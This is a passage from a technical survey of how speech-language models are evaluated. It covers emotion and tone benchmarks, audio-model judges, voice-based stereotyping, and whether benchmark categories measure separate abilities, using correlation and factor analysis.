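Five people each judged 50 single recordings in the same format as the models. They scored from 62% to 100%, a range that includes Gemini-3-Pro's 65.3%. The lowest scores came from non-native English speakers, and some of the spread may reflect disagreement over emotions, which annotators of other datasets also show. With only 50 recordings, a score of 62% is hard to distinguish from guessing. The 100% score shows that a careful listener can do the task, but the results don't establish how well a typical listener would do. On the longer conversations, human scores ranged only from 88% to 92%, so the models' failures there are much clearer.

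Most of the recordings are synthetic. The sentences came from an existing set recorded by human actors, but Miller and colleagues found that the actors often failed to express the emotions clearly, so they had OpenAI's speech synthesiser read the sentences instead. This lets them control the words and the emotion, but the judges may fail only because synthetic emotion sounds odd.

To check, they ran the test again with the actors' recordings. The share of judgments in each of the eight outcomes hardly changed for any model they checked, with rank correlations above 0.9. This is good evidence that the failures are not peculiar to synthetic speech. The result is surprising, though, because synthetic speech was used to avoid unclear acting, which should have made the emotions harder to name. The check also covers only acted versions of the same short sentences, not speech from people who are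 really angry.

The replies might also have influenced the result, because Gemini wrote them. A language model rated the two replies in each pair for qualities such as relevance and naturalness, and the median difference on both of those was one point on a five-point scale. Miller and colleagues conclude that the replies were balanced, but a one-point difference is enough for a judge to prefer one reply on those grounds alone.

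### Replying to the voice without being asked

Models that compose their own replies also respond more to words than to tone. *AEQ-Bench* (Luo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used human recordings of the same sentence in tones such as amused, angry and disgusted, with the same written background. A text model rated from 1 to 6 how well the replies were tailored to the differences. GPT-4o's replies scored 4.85 and 4.38 on two sets where the written background changed, but only 2.17 when the tone changed. Qwen3-Omni's scored 5.14 and 5.02 for background and 2.77 for tone. The older Qwen-Audio scored 4.63 for tone, but largely because it described the recordings instead of replying to the speaker.

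Sometimes a speaker's tone should not change the reply. A frustrated student who asks for the solution to an equation needs the same solution as a calm one. In *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, Luo, Lu and Salam (2026) gave eight models 353 tasks in four versions, pairing neutral or frustrated wording with a neutral or frustrated voice. The frustrated voice had no detectable effect on the accuracy of seven models, which evaluators would usually call robustness.

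But when the wording was neutral, none of the eight models labelled the frustrated voice as frustrated in more than 3.1% of clips. Their stable performance is hardly evidence of robustness to frustration they did not report. Human listeners classified excerpts correctly 65.3% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, so the frustration was faint but audible. Seven of the models recognised strongly acted anger in 73% to 100% of clips. When the wording was frustrated, the models usually detected it and still answered as accurately as before. Luo, Lu and Salam call only this result genuine robustness.

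A model may recognise a stronger vocal cue and still not act on it. This is probably what happened when the four commercial voice systems approved frightened callers' wire transfers, since *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026) found that such systems could recognise a caller's distress.

Training can change how models respond to vocal cues. For *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote questions whose best answer depends on who is asking or how they feel. For example, an adult who asks "Could you teach me how to fix my broken lamp?" needs instructions, while a child should be told to fetch an adult. Each of the 600 test questions comes in two synthetic voices that differ in age group, gender or emotion.

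GPT-4.1 gave each reply a grade $r_i$: 1 if it suited the speaker, 0 if it was general advice, and −1 if it suited the wrong kind of speaker. The PA-score, for "paralinguistic awareness", is the average grade over $N$ replies, and the PA-rate is the share of replies with a grade of 1:

$$\text{PA-score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i \qquad\qquad \text{PA-rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}(r_i = 1)$$

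From the two measures together, we can calculate the percentage of replies that received each grade. The table shows these percentages for Qwen2.5-Omni before and after training, with the PA-score in the last column.

| | Suits the speaker | General | Suits the wrong speaker | PA-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, before | 50.5 | 0 | 49.5 | 0.010 |
| Age, after | 97.3 | 0 | 2.8 | 0.945 |
| Gender, before | 15.0 | 80.0 | 5.0 | 0.100 |
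| Gender, after | 96.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0.965 |
| Emotion, before | 31.3 | 39.0 | 29.8 | 0.015 |
| Emotion, after | 74.5 | 1.3 | 24.3 | 0.503 |

The first row shows why the PA-rate can mislead. The untrained model's replies suited the speaker half the time because it addressed nearly everyone as an adult, and half the speakers were adults. It replied suitably to only five of 70 risky questions asked in a child's voice. After training, it replied suitably to 68, and Kimi-Audio improved from three to 69. A model could do equally well on those 70 questions by telling every speaker to find an adult, but the high score across both age groups rules that out.

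The emotion results are less impressive than the PA-rate suggests. Most of the gain came from the trained model giving far fewer general replies. The share of replies that suited the wrong emotion fell only from 30% to 24%.

Yang, Wang and colleagues examined the models' internal states to choose which parts to train. Simple classifiers could easily detect age, gender and emotion from the first seven of the 28 layers, but this information then faded as the models processed the meaning. The middle layers represented the same question differently depending on whether the speaker said "I'm six years old" or "I'm thirty years old", but the representations grew more alike when a child and an adult asked it without mentioning their age. The models had apparently learned that age matters to the answer, but used it only when the speaker stated it in words.

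These results have two limitations. GPT-4.1 both wrote the training replies and graded the test, so a model that learned GPT-4.1's habits would be rewarded. The training and test recordings also used the same small set of synthetic voices. When Yang, Wang and colleagues repeated the gender test with ten new speakers, Qwen2.5-Omni's replies still suited the speaker 92.0% of the time, but Kimi-Audio's fell from 96.5% to 68.5%. They report no such test for age, although mistakes about age are the ones that could injure someone.

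### When adapting becomes stereotyping

Recognising a child and recommending lipstick to a woman both involve inferring something about the user from the voice, but benchmarks differ in which of these inferences they credit. Yang, Wang and colleagues limited their published gender questions to biological differences and religious or cultural norms, excluding topics such as fashion and grooming. They also treated gender as binary and inferred it from the voice, and they acknowledge that the inferred gender may not match how a speaker identifies.

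In *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026) take the stricter position that a model should adapt to age or gender only if the user asks it to. They criticise earlier benchmarks for rewarding models that tailored replies to gender or imitated a speaker's accent without being asked. They test eight models on their own benchmark, where some tasks include a request to adapt and others measure how often a model continues a speaker's story in a stereotyped way.

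Most of the models recognised gender well but seldom used it when asked to. Stating the speaker's age or gender in writing helped them adapt considerably, but also made them more likely to stereotype. Much of the stereotyping comes from the text backbone, since the stereotypes about women and elderly people persisted when the models read a transcript instead of hearing the voice. Making a model better at using vocal traits could therefore increase both adaptation and stereotyping, and a benchmark that rewards only adaptation would count the change purely as an improvement.

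Requiring users to ask before a model adapts its answer to a trait heard in their voice seems right for product recommendations, but it is too strict for safety. A six-year-old who wants to mend a lamp will not ask for an answer suitable for six-year-olds. It makes more sense to consider how the trait affects what the answer should be. A child's age affects what is safe to do with a lamp, while a woman's voice is little evidence of which products she wants.

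The cost of mistakes matters too. Suppose 5% of an assistant's users are children, and it recognises 97% of them but also takes 3% of adults for children. Then

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.03}{0.95 \times 0.03 + 0.05 \times 0.97} \approx 37\%$$

of the people it treats as children are adults. That may be acceptable if they only have to confirm their age before hearing about weedkiller. It would be insulting if the assistant simplified everything it told them. A test set with equal numbers of children and adults hides this problem.

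Counterfactual pairs can also test for stereotyping, but in this case the right answer should stay the same across the pair. Sensitivity to accent is therefore a defect here, although it would look like a strength in a recognition test. *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI* (2026) uses recordings of men and women who say the same words and are similar in age and accent, and asks models to choose between two professions for the speaker. *VIBE* (2026) examines open-ended answers to real speech. On one of its five tasks, DeSTA's answers shifted with the speaker's accent by 27.4 on the benchmark's scale, while none of the seven other models exceeded 7.6.

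### Producing a requested manner

A model may understand a user's voice but be unable to control its own. *SpeechParaling-Bench* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests this in three tasks, with 1,001 spoken requests in English and Chinese that cover about a hundred vocal features. In the control task, the model repeats a sentence in a given manner, such as with a sigh or in a mischievous voice. In the variation task, the manner changes partway through, for example from happy to sad. In the third task, the model gets no instruction about manner and has to work out from the user's voice what to say and how to say it.

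As the audio judge, Gemini 3 Pro compared each model's answer with a fixed opponent's. A win earned one point and a tie earned half a point. In English, the opponent was Gemini Audio, whose own score is a weighted average over its comparisons with the other models.

| English | Control | Variation | Fitting the situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Audio (opponent) | 66.5 | 61.1 | 52.4 |
| GPT Audio | 46.4 | 52.9 | 57.7 |
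| Doubao Realtime Voice | 28.1 | 22.5 | 46.1 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Realtime | 6.8 | 5.0 | 48.6 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Flash | 12.5 | 7.9 | 20.2 |

In English, Qwen3-Omni-Realtime hardly ever beat Gemini Audio at following instructions about its voice, but it nearly matched it at fitting the situation. In Chinese, it scored 4.7 for following voice instructions and 49.3 for fitting the situation, but these scores are not comparable with the English ones because the opponent was Doubao. Following voice instructions is evidently a separate skill, and a model can give suitable replies without being good at it.

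Liu and colleagues also examined why replies failed to fit the situation. Gemini Audio failed on 67 of 190 Chinese items, and in 29 of those failures (43.3%) it ignored the user's voice. In one, a user says sarcastically that somebody's work is "perfect", and the model replies that it is glad they think so. In other failures, it used stock phrases or mistook the user's intention. The percentage comes from 67 failures by one model in one language, so it is a poor guide to how often voice assistants in general fail for this reason.

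Human listeners and the audio judge ranked the models almost identically, with correlations of 0.90 in Chinese and 1.00 in English. With five models, a correlation of 0.90 means that the two rankings differ only in the order of two adjacent models. This agreement supports the ranking but does not show how often the judge was right about individual pairs of replies. The judge had an easier task than the one in Miller and colleagues' test, because it received the user's words and the relevant vocal features in writing.

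### Can audio judges hear the difference?

*PARAPAIRAUDIOBENCH* (Jeon, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tested audio judges on individual comparisons, using 5,175 pairs of recordings that cover speaking style, speaking rate, emphasis, age and gender. For instance, the judge might be told that the speaker was supposed to whisper, and must then choose the recording that does this better or call a tie if both recordings meet the requirement or neither does. The table gives accuracy in percent, with human results based on 50 pairs for each dimension.

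| | People, one is better | People, tie | Gemini 2.5 Flash, one is better | Gemini 2.5 Flash, tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 86.0 | 85.3 | 79.0 | 18.0 |
| Emphasis | 95.3 | 76.0 | 82.3 | 19.3 |
| Age | 66.7 | 38.7 | 77.5 | 35.5 |
| Gender | 86.0 | 75.3 | 84.9 | 43.4 |
| Rate | 91.0 | no ties | 88.9 | no ties |

Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the five judges, came fairly close to human performance when one recording was better, and did better than people on age. It usually failed to recognise a tie, so it would typically pick a winner between two equally flat voices. Order also affected accuracy, which changed by 29.4 points on average for SpeechJudge-7B, a model trained to judge speech, depending on whether the better recording came first or second.

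Jeon and colleagues also compared pairs in which both speakers say the same words with pairs in which the words differ. On style, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% with the same words and 36.6% with different words, while people scored about 86% and 85%. On emphasis, Gemini scored lower with the same words (43.5%) than with different words (56.4%). Jeon and colleagues conclude that judges rely on the text to assess style, and that they are bad at detecting small local differences in emphasis unless the rest of the sentence also differs.

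The judges' difficulty with ties probably explains most of what looked like reliance on the text in the style result. SpeechJudge-7B recognised only 1.7% of the style ties but got 65.6% of the same-word style pairs right, so most of those pairs cannot have been ties. The human figures for same-word and different-word pairs are also identical to those for pairs with a winner and ties, respectively. If none of the same-word pairs were ties, the published totals imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 74% on different-word pairs that had a winner. That would reduce the gap between same-word and different-word pairs from 47 points to about 10. For GPT-4o Audio, the gap would reverse, with 66.2% on same-word pairs and about 72% on different-word pairs.

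*EmoS* (2026) found that models grading replies relied on the transcript and overrated answers that made sense but had the wrong tone.

How well audio judges agree with people also depends on how fine the scale is. Luo, Yao and colleagues had people and models rate replies as good, fair or poor for how supportive they sounded. GPT-4o was consistent with the human raters 88.7% of the time, slightly more than the humans were with each other. But their rule also counts two raters as consistent when one sees a tie and the other sees a difference of one grade. Under that rule, two raters choosing grades at random would be consistent 63% of the time, which is close to the 66.3% that Qwen2-Audio achieved as a judge. With a five-point scale, consistency between audio judges and people was only 43%.

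## Whether the categories measure separate abilities

A benchmark score records how a model did on particular items, but evaluators usually want to know what it can do. As Millière (2024) explains in *Language Models as Models of Language*, Noam Chomsky drew a similar distinction in linguistics between competence, a speaker's idealised knowledge of a language's grammar, and performance, the use of that knowledge in actual speech. Distraction, limited memory and slips of the tongue can make performance worse than competence. Speech researchers use "competence" more loosely, for any ability to handle words, meaning or voices, but the distinction still applies, because a score measures performance and evaluators have to infer the ability from it.

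A test score can understate or overstate a model's ability. Millière describes a comparison in which people received training and feedback before judging deeply nested sentences, while language models received none and did badly. When another researcher put several example sentences in the prompt, the model Chinchilla outperformed the people even on the hardest sentences. High scores can also mislead, since simple word counts were enough to classify every command in Fluent Speech Commands.

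A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the ability it is named after. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, complains that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were the abilities themselves. Speech evaluation has a further problem, because an evaluator who reports separate scores for words, meaning and voice is also claiming that these are separate abilities.

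### Tasks that rise and fall together

Psychologists test whether tasks measure separate abilities by looking at how scores correlate across many test-takers. If story completion and spoken questions both measure understanding of meaning, models that do well on one should do well on the other (convergent validity). If emotion recognition measures a different ability, its scores should correlate less with those two tasks than the two do with each other (discriminant validity).

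The scores in this table are invented.

| Model | Story endings | Spoken questions | Emotion | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 85 | 45 | 50 |
| B | 80 | 70 | 75 | 70 |
| C | 70 | 75 | 55 | 45 |
| D | 60 | 60 | 35 | 40 |
| E | 50 | 55 | 65 | 60 |

A rank correlation compares the order in which two tasks place the models. It is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if they are reversed. For $n$ models without ties,

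$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. Story endings and spoken questions disagree only about the order of B and C, so $\rho = 1 - 12/120 = 0.9$. Emotion and sarcasm also have a correlation of 0.9. The four correlations between a meaning task and a voice task lie between −0.2 and 0.2. This is the pattern we would expect from two separate abilities.

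Suppose instead that models A to E had scored 70, 65, 60, 50 and 45 on emotion and 65, 60, 62, 48 and 40 on sarcasm. The correlations within each category would still be 0.9, but those across categories would be 0.9 or 1, so the scores would give no reason to treat the categories as two abilities.

Scores in different categories are usually correlated, since a better model tends to be better at most things. If the categories measure separate abilities, however, correlations should be clearly lower between categories than within them. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, a 2026 benchmark for models that interpret images, includes this comparison for 18 models and 24 tasks. The average rank correlation was 0.749 for tasks in the same component and 0.534 for tasks in different components. Randomly reassigning the component labels would produce a gap that large only about once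 in 2,000 attempts. The scores therefore give some support for separating the components, although the components also overlap considerably.

Tasks can also correlate because they have the same format. If emotion and sarcasm are both tested with multiple-choice questions, a model that often fails to name an option will do badly on both, whatever it hears. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) takes the discriminant criterion from a 1959 paper by the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske, whose method measures every trait in more than one way. A speech evaluation could test both emotion and word meaning with multiple-choice questions and again with free replies. Emotion scores from the two formats should then correlate more strongly with each other than with word-meaning scores from the same format.

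### One factor or several in text models

With dozens of tasks there are too many pairs to inspect one by one. Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would account for the correlations. In the version used by Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, the standardised score of model $i$ on task $j$ is

$$p_{ij} = \sum_{c} \theta_{ic}\,\lambda_{jc} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

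Here $\theta_{ic}$ is the model's level on factor $c$, the loading $\lambda_{jc}$ is how strongly the task depends on that factor, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is whatever is specific to the task. In the invented table, the two meaning tasks would load on one factor and the two voice tasks on another.

Results from text models give reason to doubt that the categories measure separate abilities. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 language models on 10 widely used benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on this factor, so it accounts for at least 58% of the variance in each. If speech tasks followed the same pattern, the category scores would mostly measure the same general ability.

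Maimon and colleagues found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 text tasks, including long-document comprehension and graduate-level reasoning. Part of their disagreement with Haznitrama and colleagues comes from the rule for deciding how many factors to keep. Maimon and colleagues used Kaiser's rule, which keeps a factor if it explains more variance than one average task, together with a threshold for the total variance explained. Haznitrama and colleagues used parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it explains more variance than a factor from random data of the same size would. Kaiser's rule is lenient here, because even random scores for 60 models on 44 tasks would produce more than a dozen factors that pass it. However, Maimon and colleagues found that the factor structure was stable when they changed the tasks or models, so the eight factors are unlikely to be all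 noise.

They also assumed that the factors are uncorrelated. A general strength that raises all the scores then cannot appear as a correlation between factors, so it is spread over several of them. Rather similar data can therefore yield either eight factors or one dominant factor.

The factors did not always match the task names. TriviaQA and GPQA both test question answering, but TriviaQA loaded on long-document comprehension and GPQA on graduate-level reasoning. A factor analysis of speech tasks could likewise split "paralinguistics" in two, or group sarcasm with story completion.

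It is also unclear what the dominant factor measures. Test scores can be correlated without measuring the same ability, just as shoe size and vocabulary are correlated among schoolchildren because both increase with age. Model size may similarly explain the correlations between models' scores. Kearns argues that the dominant factor in such analyses is largely a proxy for the number of parameters. *CogBattery*, a 2026 study of 54 models on cognitive tests, is consistent with this. Its leading component had a correlation of 0.80 with the logarithm of model size, though it explained only 39% of the variance. The study retained another dimension, but this was unstable when the researchers resampled the model families.

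A partial correlation removes the influence of a third quantity. If $r_{xy}$ is the correlation between two tasks, and $r_{xs}$ and $r_{ys}$ are their correlations with size, then

$$r_{xy\cdot s} = \frac{r_{xy}-r_{xs}\,r_{ys}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xs}^2)(1-r_{ys}^2)}}$$

Suppose emotion and story completion scores have a correlation of 0.64, and each has a correlation of 0.8 with model size. The numerator of the partial correlation is $0.64 - 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0$, so the two tasks would be uncorrelated among models of equal size. Someone choosing between two models of about the same size then couldn't use their scores on one task to predict which would do better on the other.

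Zhu applied a similar correction for release date to 96 configurations of recent models with scores on 12 benchmarks. The correction reduced the leading factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty was large enough that there may have been no reduction. Newer models score higher partly because their abilities have improved, so correcting for date also removes some real differences in ability.

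Four of Zhu's benchmarks simulate paid professional work. They did not form their own factor, so they failed the usual test of a separate ability. But when Zhu held out each of these benchmarks in turn and predicted its scores from the others, using three factors worked better than using a single average. The improvement was modest, since the average already explained 77% of the variance, and it reversed with prediction methods based on decision trees. Still, the result shows that scores can be worth reporting separately even if they don't measure neatly separate abilities.

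None of these tests contain speech, which is the most serious limitation of the results for evaluating speech models. Factor analysis can find only abilities that the tasks exercise in different amounts, so a battery of text tests cannot show whether hearing anger in a voice is separate from understanding a story. Haznitrama and colleagues saw this limitation with their own picture puzzles, on which models' scores were almost unrelated to their average on standard benchmarks (a correlation of 0.09, from at most ten models).

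### What the speech scores show

Searches of preprints up to December 2026 found no factor analysis of speech tasks across speech-language models. Some related evidence comes from speech encoders. *SUPERB-SG* correlated the scores of 15 speech representations across its own tasks and six from the original SUPERB. Tasks that depend on content formed one cluster, and speaker and prosodic tasks formed another. This supports a division between words and voice, but not SUPERB's further division between speaker and paralinguistics. The scores also come from tests of encoders, not from the answers of finished models.

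The closest match for finished models is *Mind the Gap! Static and Interactive Evaluations of Large Audio Models* (Li, Held and colleagues, 2025). They found that five principal components explained 95% of the variance across 20 speech datasets, and concluded that the datasets measure only a few core aspects of performance. Principal components resemble factors but also include variance specific to one task. More importantly, the analysis had only nine systems, which can produce at most eight components however many abilities they have. Needing five of the eight is therefore weak evidence for a small number of abilities.

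Their published scores do allow a direct test of convergent and discriminant validity. Five of their tasks clearly concern words or meaning: transcription, intent classification, entity recognition, question answering and following spoken instructions. Five concern the voice: emotion, sarcasm, gender, age and accent. Ranking the nine systems on each task and correlating the ranks gives these averages:

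| Pairs of tasks | Number of pairs | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Both about words or meaning | 10 | 0.59 |
| Both about the voice | 10 | 0.15 |
| One of each | 25 | 0.35 |
| Both about speaker traits (gender, age, accent) | 3 | −0.26 |

The tasks about words and meaning pass the test, since their scores correlate more with each other than with scores on the voice tasks. Transcription and question answering are hard to tell apart, though, with a correlation of 0.82. The voice tasks fail, because on average their scores correlate less with each other than with scores on the tasks about words. Sarcasm scores, for instance, correlate more with scores for following instructions (0.87) than with emotion scores (0.63).

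Only eight of the 45 voice scores are above the random baseline that Li and colleagues give, and none of the age scores are. Differences between systems that are all close to guessing, or that decline to answer, are weak evidence about abilities, so they don't justify concluding that hearing emotion and hearing age have nothing in common. GPT-4o's very low gender score may reflect refusals, but leaving it out does not make any of the three correlations between speaker traits positive. The scores show that a "paralinguistic" average had little basis for the models of 2024, but not whether the same is true of recent models that do hear the voice.

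Nine systems are also too few to estimate the correlations precisely. The correlation of 0.63 between emotion and sarcasm has an approximate 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.91. With 100 systems, the same correlation would have an interval from 0.50 to 0.74.

Unreliable tests cause a further problem, because they lower correlations even when the underlying abilities are closely related. If $R_x$ and $R_y$ are the reliabilities of two tests, or how consistently each ranks the models when repeated with new items, then

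$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_x R_y}$$

If two abilities had a true correlation of 0.9 and each test had a reliability of 0.5, the test scores would correlate at only 0.45. Unreliable tests of emotion and sarcasm could therefore make one ability look like two. *CogBattery* reports a reliability for each test, and speech benchmarks could do the same by scoring two halves of their items separately.

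A proper factor analysis would need scores on every task for about 100 speech-language models, which Haznitrama and colleagues treat as the minimum. Each category should have at least three tasks, preferably in different formats. Closely related models, such as ten versions of Qwen with similar training, should not be counted as independent. The analysis should also include the score of each model's text backbone on the written questions. Otherwise, a factor shared by meaning and voice tasks might come only from the backbone's skill at answering questions.

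Existing collections cover part of this. *Putting HUMANS first* (Gan, Held and Yang, 2026) ran 18 audio models on 40 tasks with about 16,000 items, which took about 1,520 GPU hours and $2,400 in fees. At the same average per model, 100 models would take about 8,400 GPU hours and $13,000 in fees, which is expensive for a university group but not for a large company.

*MAEB* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger table of results for encoders. It tested more than 50 audio models, most of them not speech-language models, and assembled a collection of 98 tasks. Models good at acoustic tasks were often poor at linguistic ones, which suggests separate abilities. The full collection is a better starting point for testing this than the 30 tasks of the main benchmark. To save computing time, the researchers left out of the benchmark any task whose model rankings had a correlation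 above 0.8 with those of a task they kept. This is sensible for a leaderboard, but it discards the strongest evidence of convergent validity.

### What models store and what they use

Researchers can also look for separate abilities inside a model. They train probes, which are simple classifiers that each predict one property, such as the speaker's emotion, from the model's internal vectors. They train a probe on each layer to find where the property is easiest to predict.

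In speech encoders, lower layers hold more information about the speaker and upper layers more about content, according to a finding cited in *Self-Supervised Learning for speech recognition with Intermediate layer supervision* (2021). In the same paper, adding a training objective at intermediate layers of the encoder HuBERT improved its performance on content and semantic tasks but worsened it on speaker tasks. Storing more content information thus seems to leave an encoder less capacity for speaker information, at least under that kind of training.

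Information can also be separate within a layer. In 2023, Liu, Tang and Goldwater reported that speech encoders hold speaker and phonetic information in nearly orthogonal directions. Two directions $s$ and $p$ are orthogonal if $s \cdot p = 0$. Moving a vector along $s$ then changes the apparent speaker but not the vector's position along $p$, so a probe for the speech sound gives the same result. However, two single directions can easily be nearly orthogonal by chance. In a space of 768 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically only about $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.04$. Removing one kind of information without losing the other is stronger evidence of separation. *ContentVec* (2022) trained an encoder to suppress speaker information, and the encoder's performance on content and semantic tasks improved. The paper's SUPERB tests left out emotion, so we cannot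 tell from them whether this training also suppressed information about the speaker's mood.

The categories do not correspond closely to separate layers in speech-language models. Yang, Wang and colleagues could read age, gender and emotion from the same early layers, although age and gender are speaker traits and emotion is part of speaking style.

A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information. Suppose a layer passes on its vector $h$ by multiplying it by a matrix $W$, and the speaker's mood changes $h$ by an amount $a$ along a direction $m$. If $Wm = 0$, then

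$$W(h + a\,m) = Wh$$

If $Wm$ were zero, a probe that reads $h$ could identify the mood perfectly, but the rest of the model would receive the same input for every mood. In practice $Wm$ is probably small rather than zero. This would help explain why Koduru and colleagues and Peng and colleagues found a gap between what classifiers could detect and what the models answered.

The probe may also learn the task by itself, since researchers train it on labelled examples and a powerful probe can memorise accidental patterns. Millière describes a control in which researchers shuffle the labels and retrain the probe. If it does almost as well on the shuffled labels, its original success is poor evidence about the model.

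A strong probe result does not reliably predict how well an encoder performs. *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025) compared measures of the information in each layer with performance on tasks such as recognising speech sounds. For wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, layers with more phonetic information did better at recognising speech sounds. The relationship was much weaker across all six encoders, mainly because of the data2vec models.

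To find out whether a model uses the information it stores, researchers have to change its internal state and see whether its answers change. In amnesic probing, they remove the information a probe relies on and measure how much the model's performance drops. Millière reports that, in text models, removing information that a probe could read very accurately sometimes had little effect. One weakness of this method is that BERT, a text model, could often recover in later layers what researchers had removed in earlier ones.

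Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, use this idea to define a model's competence at a task as the degree to which its answers depend on the properties that determine the right answer and not on others. For choosing between "cross" and "crosses", the answer should depend on whether the subject is plural but not on a descriptive phrase added after it. They change the model's internal representation of each property and check whether its answer responds as it should. A speech version could alter the representation of emotion in a model that has heard an angry "You finished the report". The model should then change its answer about how the speaker feels, but still answer "the report" when asked what the addressee finished. Altering the representation of the speaker's age should affect neither answer. This is a stricter standard than a benchmark score,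 because a model that gets the right answer from the wording of the question would fail.

A model may store two kinds of information separately, and use both, without having a separate ability for each. Phonetic and emotional information may lie in orthogonal directions, but the same text backbone has to read the test question, compare the options and name one, so a weakness there lowers scores on both kinds of task. Two separate abilities can also share stored information. One representation of pitch could help a model recognise both spoken questions and angry speakers, but the model could learn to use it for only the first.

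Training experiments test more directly whether abilities are separate, by improving one and checking whether others change too. Peng and colleagues' training improved Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on stress and intonation but not on questions answerable from the words. This is good evidence that the two abilities can develop separately, at least in that model. Yosha and colleagues' experiments suggest a further division within prosody, since their model's scores for detecting stress and interpreting it did not change together.

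## Comparing models with separate scores

Buyers and developers already use category scores to choose between models, even though it is unsettled whether the categories are separate abilities. The case for doing so has three premises:

1. Two models can have equal averages and different abilities.
2. Category scores show where the difference lies.
3. The difference comes from the models and not from the test.

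Someone who wants a model that notices distress in a caller's voice needs all three. If the last one fails, for example, one model may score higher only because it refused fewer questions.

### A tie on MMSU

The table gives the original MMSU scores that Wang and colleagues published for each group of questions, in percent. They cover models from 2025 and earlier, so the ranking is out of date, but they include the near tie between Gemini-1.5-Pro and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B described earlier.

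| | Questions | Gemini-1.5-Pro | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Kimi-Audio | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Perception:* meaning | 635 | 57.06 | 55.12 | 57.64 | 87.10 |
| Sound patterns (phonology) | 935 | 53.60 | 37.33 | 42.30 | 94.32 |
| Paralinguistic | 1,010 | 31.23 | 39.35 | 35.74 | 92.88 |
| *Reasoning:* meaning | 1,108 | 79.47 | 88.00 | 81.77 | 82.16 |
| Sound patterns (phonology) | 977 | 83.46 | 81.37 | 76.65 | 87.60 |
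| Paralinguistic | 335 | 46.33 | 48.36 | 55.22 | 89.12 |
| All | 5,000 | 60.68 | 60.57 | 59.28 | 89.72 |

If two models have totals $A$ and $B$ and scores $a_k$ and $b_k$ in group $k$, then

$$A - B = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,(a_k - b_k)$$

where $n_k$ is the number of questions in the group and $N$ is 5,000. Gemini's lead of 16.3 points on perceiving sound patterns is therefore worth 3.0 points of the total. Qwen's lead on reasoning about meaning takes back 1.9 of them, and its lead on perceiving paralinguistic information takes back 1.6. No other group contributes more than about 0.4.

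Luck is a poor explanation for these three differences. The standard error of a difference between two models on $n$ questions is roughly

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a) + b(1-b)}{n}}$$

The standard error for perceiving sound patterns is 2.3 points, so Gemini's lead is about seven standard errors. Qwen's two leads are 5.5 and 3.8 standard errors. The differences in the remaining groups are all below 1.3 standard errors and could easily be noise.

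So these two models do differ despite their tied overall scores, but other tied models differ less. *AudioRSI* (2026) reports that its model of the same name scored 62.52% on MMSU, compared with 62.08% for Ke-Omni-R. AudioRSI was 1.5 points worse on perception and 2.5 points better on reasoning. These differences are only about one and two standard errors, respectively, so they are weak evidence of a trade-off.

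### Newer models

Several models in use in 2026 have scores by category. The Gemini and GPT figures below come from *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), and the Qwen figures from *Audio-DeepThinker* (2026). P stands for perception and R for reasoning.

| | All | Meaning, P | Sound patterns, P | Paralinguistic, P | Meaning, R | Sound patterns, R | Paralinguistic, R |
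|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.60 | 90.08 | 76.79 | 79.41 | 88.36 | 87.41 | 61.19 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.28 | 80.94 | 68.98 | 65.45 | 92.06 | 90.38 | 57.01 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 76.88 | 80.47 | 55.61 | 80.30 | 89.53 | 85.67 | 51.64 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 76.86 | 76.06 | 56.68 | 80.99 | 90.70 | 84.95 | 52.84 |
| GPT-audio-1.5 | 63.40 | 82.20 | 64.06 | 29.11 | 90.61 | 65.71 | 32.54 |

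The two versions of Qwen3-Omni have the same total score. They differ by 4.4 points on perceiving meaning and by no more than 1.2 on any other score, so the total describes this pair quite well. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-Omni-Instruct are only 1.4 points apart in total, but Gemini leads by 12.3 points on perceiving sound patterns and trails by 15.5 on perceiving paralinguistic information. The older Gemini and Qwen models differed in the same directions.

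Gemini 3.1 Pro's total score is about seven points below the students'. It scores higher than they do on both kinds of question about meaning, but 28 points lower on paralinguistic reasoning.

Category scores can also reveal a drop in one skill when the total rises. *Audio-DeepThinker* describes further training of Qwen3-Omni-Instruct that raised its total score by 0.4 points and its score on perceiving sound patterns by 4.2 points. Its score on paralinguistic reasoning fell from 52.84% to 45.97%. The drop amounts to 23 questions out of 335, or 1.8 standard errors, so it may be due to chance, but a developer who cares about sarcasm would want to check.

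### How precisely a category locates the difference

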